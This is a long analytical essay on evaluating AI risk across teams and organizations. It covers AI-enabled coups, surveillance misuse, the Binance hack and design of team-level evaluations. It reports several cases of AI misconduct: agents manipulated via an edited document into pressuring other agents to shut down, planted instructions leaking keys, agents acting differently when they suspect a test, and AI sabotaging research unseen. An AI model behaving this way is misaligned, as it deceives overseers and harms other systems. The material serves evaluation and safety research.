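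1. Until now, anyone who wanted to take power illegally has needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers, police and officials.
2. Some of those people may refuse or inform, which stops some attempts and deters others.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI could do most of their work, eventually including the fighting.
4. A small group could control that AI.
5. Courts, rivals and the public would not stop the group in time.

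Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give three ways the fourth premise could come true. Leaders could openly deploy AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into AI systems that everyone else trusts. Or a few people could have sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's.

A plot's risk of exposure depends heavily on how many people it needs. If each person independently has a 1% chance of informing, someone in a plot of 1,000 people will almost certainly inform (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is over 99.99%). In a plot of 20, the chance is about 18%, and the leader can choose the 20 most loyal people.

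One objection is that leaders have always had other ways to deal with people who might refuse, such as not telling them what they are working on. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Replacing such people with AI would help leaders little, but it would matter much more for orders that nobody could misunderstand, such as an order to fire on a crowd.

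The third premise is the furthest from being true today. AI can replace programmers and analysts far more easily than it can replace soldiers, and arresting opponents or occupying a parliament still requires people to be physically present. Before AI could do this work, a country would have to put it in charge of many of its weapons, which would give others time to notice and object. But competition between armies might lead countries to do this anyway, for reasons unrelated to a coup.

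The fourth premise can also fail, because AI systems may refuse orders. A model that rejects illegal ones could be a stricter check than a frightened official, and a leader couldn't threaten its family. But copies of a model tend to behave alike, so one change in training could remove the refusals of every copy, whereas a leader who wants to corrupt 1,000 officials has to win over each one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and making sure that no small group has sole access to the most capable systems.

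The last premise depends mainly on how far ahead the group is in AI. Opponents, courts and other countries can use AI to detect and resist a coup if theirs is of similar quality, but they may not be able to if one organization is far ahead. That depends on who has access to a model, so it can't be determined by testing the model.

Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind. The nearest cases in Anthropic's 2026 report concern surveillance and propaganda. One user, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Malian law requires a court order for access to certain records, but at the user's request, the platform writes a report on any phone number without checking for one.

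A larger engineering team might have included somebody who objected or told a journalist, but this is only a guess, since human engineers have built plenty of surveillance systems without doing either. Losing the court order more certainly removed a safeguard, because a judge no longer had the chance to refuse. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but this did not affect the platform, which was already running on local models.

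A pro-Russian media operation in the Central African Republic used AI to control its staff rather than replace them. Claude wrote contracts that required loyalty to the country's president, and it drafted criteria for scoring employees' articles. The operators scored the articles, then asked Claude which employees to keep or dismiss. Claude refused to help name real people as militants, which would have exposed them to action by the security forces. The refusal may have protected those people, but it didn't prevent the operation from using Claude to manage its staff.

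A model would get the same score on a coding test whether it was later used to build the Malian platform or a telephone company's billing system. To notice the danger, evaluators would need a threat model in which they identify the people whose agreement an organization normally needs and which of them AI makes unnecessary.

### The theft from Binance

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blames the North Korean group TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies it. Binance's own account, described by Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, covers five months:

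- In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets (the systems that hold customers' cryptocurrency) downloaded a developer tool that contained malicious software. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned what he did and who his colleagues were.
- In September, someone claiming to work for a company that didn't exist contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that infected his computer.
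- On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious program on the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes and then moved on to others.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said that the only new element was the victim's AI. The attackers otherwise relied on familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter and reused credentials, and Segal said that "none of it required a model". This suggests the attackers could have managed without AI of their own, though they may have used some. They might have managed without Binance's tool as well, since they already controlled an engineer's computer.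 So although the theft is good evidence that a company's AI can become part of an attack, it does little to show that this attack succeeded because of the AI.

Evaluators who test what a model can do for an attacker would miss this risk. Harm also depends on how the target organizes its work, t, so a more accurate version of the earlier notation is f(c, o, t). A company that gives an AI tool access to many employees' systems changes t, which can raise its risk even if the attackers have the same model as before, or none.

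AI companies have similar weaknesses. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then exposed the keys it held. The criminal then used similar methods to attack about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to reach an unreleased version of Claude, but never succeeded in reaching it.

Segal also pointed out that employees who suspect a job interview was fake have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting they were looking for another job. He has no information that this happened at Binance. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish people who report such mistakes. Cybore sells a product for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has an interest in the subject, but this advice doesn't involve buying anything from him.

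### Getting paid, trusting partners and finding staff

The thieves stole the money in minutes, but turning it into something they could spend was much slower. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that they made thousands of apparently automated transactions over the following days to disguise where the money came from. By 3 November, Binance reported that about $2.85 billion had been stopped. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) puts the figure at $2.7 billion, including more than $1.2 billion that US authorities obtained court permission to seize or restrain.

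Laundering is therefore a real but partial limit. About $3.5 billion had still not been recovered, more than four times the ransomware payments that investigators traced worldwide in 2025. Automation may also weaken the limit, since blockchain security firms report that the thieves used new automated methods to launder the money. But automation doesn't have to involve AI, and Greig doesn't report how much of it did.

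Estimated ransomware payments hardly changed in 2025, although criminals claimed many more attacks, which suggests that AI has not yet transformed criminal income. AI may have helped with the extra attacks, but it did not make victims more willing to pay. This is consistent with payment, rather than hacking, now being the main bottleneck. But these figures cover only one kind of crime and don't measure AI's effect on espionage, which doesn't depend on victims paying.

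A lack of trust limits the sale of services between criminals. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Criminals defrauded in this way can't easily go to the police. The more common such frauds are, the more valuable it is to have partners with a good reputation, which takes years to build and which an AI model can't supply. People who work alone with AI agents rely less on partners, which may be part of the appeal of the one-person operations.

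AI has probably loosened the limits on recruitment the most. North Korea has long placed IT workers in foreign companies under false identities to earn money for the government. It used to train them for years, which limited how many it could send. In 2025 Anthropic found workers who seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without Claude but held engineering jobs. The government still has to find and supervise people, but it can choose from a much larger group.

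Research on criminal forums suggests that cybercriminals have been short of more than technical skill. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton, Hutchings and colleagues (2020) found that running criminal services involves a lot of tedious work, such as maintaining servers and answering customers' questions, and that boredom drives some people out of the business. The study predates today's AI models, so it can't show how much these models have changed the business. It does suggest that a model that is reliable at routine support may make more difference to these businesses than one that is better at hacking, but dangerous-capability evaluations concentrate on hacking.

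## How to test a team instead of a task

To cover a criminal service's routine support work as well as its hacking, evaluators would need a system-level evaluation, which scores the whole arrangement of models, tools and people on its joint result. They could run one in five steps:

1. Choose an actor and state its budget, staff and time.
2. List the ways it could plausibly organize the work.
3. Let testers invent other ways.
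4. Try each arrangement with an older and a newer model, on the same tasks and with the same budget.
5. Score what the group achieves together and how its members behave.

### An actor with a budget

Almost any model looks more capable with more computing power and better people around it, so any estimate of what a team could do with a model has to specify the team. Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly narrow the question to what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time.

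For example, the actor might be a ransomware group of five people, two of them programmers, with $50,000 and three months. Every arrangement has to fit within these limits, so if the group uses 45 agents, it has to pay for all of them from that budget. Evaluators can also simulate the criminal market by letting the group buy a working password for one of the test machines at the price a broker would charge.

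Evaluators need to test more than one kind of user, because the same model can help different groups in different ways. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organized groups can pool their skills and equipment to act on what they learn. States may gain proportionally less because they can already do so much, but a small improvement could matter more in a well-equipped laboratory.

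In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) sort attackers into five levels of "operational capacity" to work out how well AI companies need to protect their research secrets. A team test could use similar levels to set the team's budget and staff.

### Arrangements on the list and off it

The list can start with arrangements that people have already used, such as a lead agent with helpers, equal agents with a shared record, or one person directing several agents. Changing one feature at a time helps. Cursor changed the flow of information, and Anthropic changed the agents' job titles. A single test that changed both couldn't have separated the two effects.

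Testers then try to beat the best arrangement on the list, perhaps for a bonus. They should also let the agents organize themselves in some runs. The agents on the unauthorized message board, for example, came up with personal mailboxes, which few evaluators would have thought to list.

When testers try many arrangements, one can look best by luck. Suppose they try ten arrangements ten times each, and each has a true success rate of 10%. There is about a 52% chance that at least one will succeed three or more times and look much better than the others by luck alone. Testers therefore need to run the best arrangement again on new tasks and report only the new result.

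The list will never be complete, and Goemans and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to anticipate everything that later users could get out of a model. Suppose testers try 19 arrangements, and attackers' arrangements are equally good on average. The chance that one attacker's arrangement beats all 19 is 1 in 20. But if 100 criminal groups each try one, the chance that at least one beats the testers' best is 100/119, or about 84%.

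This is a strong objection to treating the best result as a maximum, but it doesn't make the test useless. The 84% is the chance that the best result will be beaten by any margin, perhaps only one percentage point. Testers can roughly estimate the likely margin from their own progress. If the best success rate rose from 38% to 40% over the last ten arrangements, a large improvement is probably harder to find than if it rose from 20% to 40%. Testers can also monitor how people use the model after its release and add the arrangements they find to the test.

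### Scoring the result and the conduct

The main score should measure an outcome the actor wants, such as the number of test networks it takes over. Counting each agent's finished tasks could be as misleading as counting pull requests. Evaluators should also record how much human time each success took, because human time limits how many targets a small group can handle.

Evaluators should score agents' conduct separately from their task results, because a count of captured flags would not have revealed the attack on Hugging Face. They would record whether agents left the test environment, deceived people or ignored a colleague's objection. They would measure ability with a version of the model that has no safety training, and use the released version to check whether a team still refuses harmful requests.

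### A two-by-two example

Suppose evaluators test an older and a newer model, each working alone and in a team, and give all four arrangements the same budget. The true chances of taking over a test network are:

| | One agent | Team | Gain from the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| Newer model | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

Evaluators who tested only single agents would see success rise from 5% to 10%. If they had also tested a team with the older model, they might add its 3-point gain and expect 13% from a team with the newer one. The true figure is 40%. The difference of 27 percentage points is the interaction, the extra gain from having the better model and the team together:

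(0.40 − 0.10) − (0.08 − 0.05) = 0.27.

A positive interaction means that, on this measure, ability and organization are complements. To find out how many runs it takes to detect one, start with the uncertainty in each success rate. If the true rate is p, the rate that evaluators observe over n independent runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The interaction combines four separate rates, so its variance is the sum of theirs:

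(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.60)/n = 0.4511/n.

A two-sided 5% test counts an interaction as real if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing this test (80% power), the true interaction must be a further 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in all. This gives

0.27 = 2.80 × √(0.4511/n),

and therefore n = 2.80² × 0.4511/0.27², or about 49 runs for each of the four combinations and 196 in total.

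For safety tests, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends at least 95% power, because missing a real danger does more harm than raising a false alarm. That raises the number of runs to about 81 per combination, or 324 in total. Both figures are approximate, because at a 5% success rate evaluators would expect only two or three successes in 49 runs, so they should check the plan by simulation before starting.

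The runs also need to use different networks, because forty-nine attacks on one network would show little about any other. Evaluators can still reuse each network across all four combinations, which makes the comparison more precise if some networks are easier than others.

The cost depends mostly on how long each run is. Anthropic's 45 agents used 27 million tokens in their search for software flaws. If each of the 196 runs used the same number, the experiment would take about 5.3 billion tokens. Prices vary widely between models, but at an assumed average of $10 per million tokens, the total would be about $53,000. If each run instead cost $20,000, as did the project in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, the total would be about $3.9 million. Neither total includes the cost of building the test networks. Cost is therefore a weak objection to team tests on short tasks but a serious one for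 long projects.

A small interaction can also take many runs to detect. If the newer model's team succeeded only 20% of the time, the interaction would be 7 points, and evaluators would need about 595 runs per combination.

A developer deciding whether to release the newer model can save money by skipping the older one. Telling a 40% success rate from a 10% one takes about 29 runs of each arrangement, or 58 in total. Runs with the older model are useful for planning because they show whether teams gain more as models improve. If so, a safety margin that was large enough for the last model may be too small for the next.

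### Trials with people

Teams of agents are relatively cheap to test because evaluators can run as many as they can pay for. Trials with people are slower, but they can show how well human groups learn to use a model.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends testing at least three conditions: a person or group working alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and the two working together. Uplift is the result with AI divided by the result without it. Running the AI alone shows whether the people add anything. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. But the AI alone often did better than the novices using it, so the novices were not getting the most out of it.

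Novices gained much less in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a series of tasks related to producing a virus. Half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

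The AI may still have helped. The people with AI tended to get further through the individual steps. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Far fewer people finished than they had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

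*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that researchers who want to claim safety show that the effect lies within limits set in advance, because failing to find a significant difference isn't enough. It gives a fivefold uplift as an example of a worrying effect. By that standard, the Active Site estimate is reassuring about the models and novices studied, but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

The result may already be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organization RAND, found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice on a planning step that needed no laboratory skill. Of the participants with AI, 56 seemed to pass this step, but only 29 went into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on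 part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore probably a weaker barrier in this trial than it first appeared. The reanalysis also reports that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial with current models could find more uplift.

### What a trial of groups would add

Active Site tested one organizational form, a novice working alone. It blocked email and messaging, and participants could read online forums but not post on them. These rules suited a study of what AI could do for someone without other people's help, but they left out how a group could have used the same models. For example, a member who was good at questioning the AI could have done it for everyone, while someone with steadier hands did the laboratory work.

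To see how much this could matter, suppose a project needs three skills, and 70%, 20% and 35% of novices can learn them in the time available. If the skills are independent, about 5% of novices learn all three. If five novices work separately, there is a 22% chance that at least one of them finishes. If they share the work, so that each part goes to someone who can do it, the chance is 59%. Now suppose AI raises the share who can learn the hardest skill from 20% to 60%:

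| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One novice | 5% | 15% | 3.0 | 10 points |
| Five novices sharing the work | 59% | 87% | 1.5 | 28 points |

The lone novice looks like the greater concern by the ratio, but the group does by the difference in percentage points. With AI, the group is about six times as likely to succeed as the novice. Readers can't tell this from the ratio alone, so trials of groups should report the success rates themselves.

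The example assumes that the five people trust each other, notice who is good at what and don't get in each other's way. Many real groups fail at this, as Aum Shinrikyo did, and only a trial with people could show how often that happens.

Researchers have already run at least one small trial of this kind. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier RAND study that randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack on paper, with or without an AI model. RAND found no significant difference, but with so few teams it could have missed a large one, and the models dated from 2023. RAND also compared teams with AI only to teams without it, so the study couldn't show whether working in a team changed the effect of AI.

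In Gupta and colleagues' own trial, run largely by Amazon, some participants had AI from the beginning, while others first wrote a plan without it and then used it to revise the plan. The participants worked individually, but the same design would be a useful addition to tests of groups. A group that has AI from the start can build its work around the model, as Keating built a factory around group drive. A group that gets AI later may just fit the model into its existing routine, as the mill at Taftville did with its motor. If the first kind of group did much better, a trial that gave AI to established teams would underestimate what teams that started with AI could do.

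Trials of groups need many people because members influence each other, so each group counts as one result. A trial that needed 49 results for each of four combinations, two with individuals and two with groups of five, would need 588 people. One of the Active Site researchers puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant (METR, 2026). At the same average, a trial with 588 people would cost about $7.3 million, though some costs would not grow with the number of participants.

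The post says finding good staff is a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. It also says trials of expert teams will probably be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

Evaluators could save money by having AI models play the people whom an agent has to ask for information or approval. But Barres and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether simulated people are valid substitutes for real ones. For example, a simulated criminal partner who never gets bored or steals the ransom would make a gang look more reliable than it is. Evaluators could give the same harmless job to some groups with real colleagues and others with simulated ones, and check whether the same arrangements do best in both. If they do, simulation may be good enough for choosing between arrangements, even if the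 success rates are wrong.

Trials can also take too long to keep up with new models. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site was running its trial. METR's post suggests holding large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for the models released in between. It adds that even a good trial may understate what a model can do, because people need time to learn to use the model and other developers may take months to build tools around it.

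*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes filling the gaps between trials by using past results to estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. For groups, this could miss the effects of organization, just as task-level evaluations do. In the two-by-two example, the newer model doubled a single agent's success rate but multiplied the team's by five. A formula based on individuals would miss most of the team's improvement, so researchers would need to fit a separate formula for each organizational form, using data that hardly anyone has collected.

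### Two weeks with live agents

Evaluators can also set up a group of agents in something close to real conditions and invite people to break it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe how twenty AI researchers tried to break a group of six agents over two weeks in February 2026. Each agent had an owner, a virtual machine, a lasting memory and an email account, and shared a chat server with people and other agents. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches.

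In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher later edited the document to add invented holidays on which agents had to behave in certain ways. On one holiday, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down, and it sent another agent manipulative emails. Ash refused such instructions about half the time, but always complied eventually after the researcher reworded them. It also gave the link to another agent without being asked, which could have let the researcher influence that agent. Testing Ash alone would have shown that an outsider could manipulate it through the document, but not that Ash could expose other agents to the same manipulation.

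Agents also helped each other resist suspicious requests. When a researcher asked two agents to move some files, one refused and the other agreed. The one that refused later warned the other that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and the second agent promised to be more careful. But Shapira and colleagues found no record of the promise in the second agent's memory files, so it might not have kept its promise.

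Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out which failures were possible, and a single clear example is enough for that. They did not try to estimate how often failures happen, and they had no comparison group. They also did not follow the agent software's security advice against letting untrusted people message an agent directly, so a more careful company might see fewer problems. A live trial like this can help researchers choose which arrangements and kinds of misconduct to include in a controlled experiment, but it can't provide the success rates.

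It also showed little about how agents would organize themselves. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents kept asking for instructions even when told to work independently. Five months later, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test organized themselves without anyone asking them to. The models and incentives were different, so two uneventful weeks with one group of agents are poor evidence of what another group will do.

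Agents may also behave unusually well, or deliberately do badly, if they suspect a test. Two agents in the live trial received an email from someone pretending to be their owner, and one replied, "If this is a test of whether I'll fall for social engineering: I won't." The problem is worse with a team, because one agent that notices the test can tell the rest. If each of 45 agents independently has a 5% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is about 90%.

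Evaluators can read the agents' messages and compare runs in which an agent mentions being tested with runs in which none does. This wouldn't catch agents that suspected a test but didn't say so. More realistic tests would help, but the most realistic ones give agents access to real systems, where they can do damage.

### Results that could help criminals

If testers discover a better way to run a ransomware group, a real group could use it. An organizational form may be easier to steal than a model, because a few pages of instructions, like Conti's manual, can be enough to copy the organization. Goemans and colleagues note that once people know how to build an effective scaffold, the knowledge spreads freely.

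One partial answer is to use harmless tasks that pose the same organizational problems. In the task about employees' start dates after a merger, for example, evaluators could give each member of a group one of the conflicting documents and set a deadline. The group would have to share and reconcile information, but nobody would learn anything about crime. To add the problem of trust, evaluators could run a treasure hunt in which any member can keep the whole prize.

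Harmless test tasks leave out fear of arrest and the need for secrecy, which greatly hindered weapons programmes. Evaluators therefore need evidence that team arrangements that do well on a harmless task also do well on a more realistic one. They could add the six conditions from Barres and colleagues to the index of task similarity proposed in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. A puzzle that matched a break-in's technical difficulty but needed no cooperation would then count as a poor substitute.

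Evaluators can also limit what they publish. Active Site had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts who assessed the risks of publication before approving it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that government AI institutes keep study plans in a restricted archive and have independent experts review the methods before a study begins. For a team test, evaluators could publish how much the best arrangement improved on a single agent, but share the arrangement only with reviewers and people who defend likely targets.

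Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, since outside researchers can't repeat an experiment without knowing what the team did. Secrecy is easiest to justify when the arrangement is new and would work with models anyone can download, because a developer can't withdraw those models. If criminals already use the arrangement, secrecy mostly hides it from defenders.

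## How to measure effects inside working organizations

Companies keep rearranging their work around a model for years after a team test ends. Tracking those changes requires deployment-context evaluation, which measures an AI system where people use it, including how the people and organizations around it change.

AI companies are a good place to start measuring, because they use each new model before anyone else and keep detailed records of their work. The effects there also matter because, if AI speeds up AI research, everyone else has less time to prepare for what the next model can do.

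### Why research scores do not show a laboratory's speed

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on tests of research-related work, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, is doubling about every 3.6 months. But these are largely software tasks, and an AI laboratory also has to choose which ideas to try, run experiments with limited computing power, and interpret the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out much of what makes research hard, such as unclear goals and coordination between projects.

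A simple model shows how much the rest of the laboratory matters. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats progress as proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power that runs experiments. If AI lets researchers do four times as much work and C stays the same, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. If AI lets them do only 1.6 times as much, progress becomes about 1.3 times as fast.

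Both of those inputs come from a real disagreement. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Anthropic's staff put their average productivity gain from Mythos at four times, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates about 1.6 times. Todd also doubts the higher figure, because the survey was informal and leaned towards the heaviest users, and because software engineers in an earlier METR study had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

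Counting output avoids relying on opinions but requires other assumptions. METR (2026) estimated what an eightfold increase in Anthropic's code would imply for researchers' productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, their productivity rises by a factor of 2.83 (8^0.5) under a standard economic model. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the factor is between 2.33 and 2.66. These estimates hold only if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI needs twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in output is fourfold and the factor falls to 2. Lines may be worth less now, since the programmers in Demirer and colleagues' study wrote 17 times as many lines but put out only 30% more releases.

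People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who can make ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast at making charts, but may need only two. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) therefore asked people about the value of their work as well as its speed. METR thinks value is closer to what matters for research progress, though respondents find it harder to judge.

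An experiment could measure some of these effects by choosing at random which tasks people may use AI for. METR (2026) tried this with software developers and found that they avoided including tasks they would hate to do without AI. One developer compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Suppose AI saves a developer three-quarters of the time on five tasks and none on another five. If the developer leaves the first five out, the experiment will show no benefit. METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments, in which developers might follow the rules more closely. But once a whole company has reorganized around AI, it may have nobody still working the old way for comparison.

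### What a company's own records could show

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that track how far AI has automated AI research, how fast AI is progressing and whether people can still oversee the work. Several of these metrics would reveal organizational changes that testing a model could not.

Software could record how many hours researchers spend writing code, designing experiments, directing AI agents and checking what the agents produce. A shift from writing to directing would show that researchers were becoming managers of AI agents. But these hours don't measure how carefully researchers check the work. If a researcher's review time doubles from five hours a week to ten while the amount of work to review grows eightfold, each piece of work gets a quarter of the time it used to, even though oversight seems to have doubled.

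A fall in the number of researchers could mean that a few people now direct work that used to take many. It would also leave fewer people in a position to notice a mistake or refuse an order. But headcount may stay high or even grow while AI takes over most of the work. Chan and colleagues note that people can become more valuable before full automation, because their remaining tasks are the bottleneck.

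Computing records would show how much of a company's computing power its own AI agents use. If that amount grows faster than the amount customers use, agents are probably doing more of the research. Comparing the two helps separate automation from ordinary growth. A real change could still go undetected if models become more efficient, because agents could then do more work with less computing power.

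Capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes on computing rather than on pay and other costs, is simpler to calculate. It should rise as AI takes over people's work, but it can also rise for unrelated reasons. For example, a laboratory that spends $400 million on computing and $100 million on everything else has a capital share of 80%. If the price of computing goes up by half, the share rises to 86% without anyone changing how they work.

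Some of the most revealing changes are in how much authority AI has. Chan and colleagues suggest a short survey each time a company makes a high-stakes decision, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. Staff would record whether AI proposed the options and whether people adopted its recommendation without significant changes. Staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. A list of what AI systems may do without human approval is harder to distort, but it shows only the formal rules, so it would not reveal that a manager approves every request within seconds.

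Companies could also track oversight failures, including defects in AI-produced work and cases where an AI tried to sabotage research or hide what it had done. But a company may record fewer problems because its reviewers are missing more of them. Suppose a laboratory's AI agents cause 100 serious defects one year and reviewers catch 80% of them. The next year the agents cause 200, but the reviewers are overworked and catch only 30%. The recorded number falls from 80 to 60 even though the true number has doubled.

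Another of the 14 metrics could help correct this error. In a controlled test, a company tells an AI to sabotage some research and measures how often the company's oversight systems detect it. If they detect 30% of attempts, 60 recorded cases suggest about 200 real ones. This correction works only if the systems detect real sabotage at the same rate, and they might not, because an AI that sabotages research without being told to might hide it better than one following instructions.

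### METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the evidence was inadequate. It criticized the survey's sample size, the framing of the questions and the lack of detail in the answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

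METR objected more broadly that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. A company that asks only whether a model can replace a researcher may miss a shift to each researcher directing ten agents.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. If it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. Other outsiders were in a worse position to judge because, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

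In the public version of its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A factor of 2 is part of a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it sees or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI's work on research is a plausible cause.

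The private version of the August report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2 and that it called exceeding 2 "plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore a poor description of an estimate so close to 2.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

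METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combined a survey with an investigation inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had earlier suggested that a third party should survey or interview staff.

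METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main measurement used an index that combines many benchmark scores, and its result depended on the method:

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
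| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The figure may have dropped to 1.4 because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the 1.9 estimate with a figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier, and attributes the rise to the unreleased internal models that METR could include.

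A laboratory's product is a better model, so task scores can measure what the whole organization achieved, including its staff, computers and AI agents, even though, as argued earlier, they don't show its speed. The scores still have the usual weaknesses of benchmarks. Anthropic's models are close to the maximum on more and more of them, and faster progress on well-specified tasks need not mean equally fast progress on anything else.

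The estimate can't show whether Anthropic has passed its threshold, because 2 lies well inside the confidence interval. METR also used a different baseline, comparing recent progress with a period that ended in October 2025, whereas the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold, though it accepts that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

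METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Tadepalli objects that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. He calculates that this reduces AI's share to less than half.

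His formula shows why the share is hard to pin down. Suppose AI doubles what researchers get done and the company doubles its computing power for experiments to keep up. Progress is then twice as fast. AI alone would have made it 46% faster, and the computing power alone 37% faster. The remaining 17 percentage points come from combining the two, so they can't be attributed to either one alone. One could also credit AI with the computing power's contribution, since the company bought it because of AI. The distinction is still useful to a regulator, because limiting the computing power for experiments would slow progress even if AI had created the demand for it.

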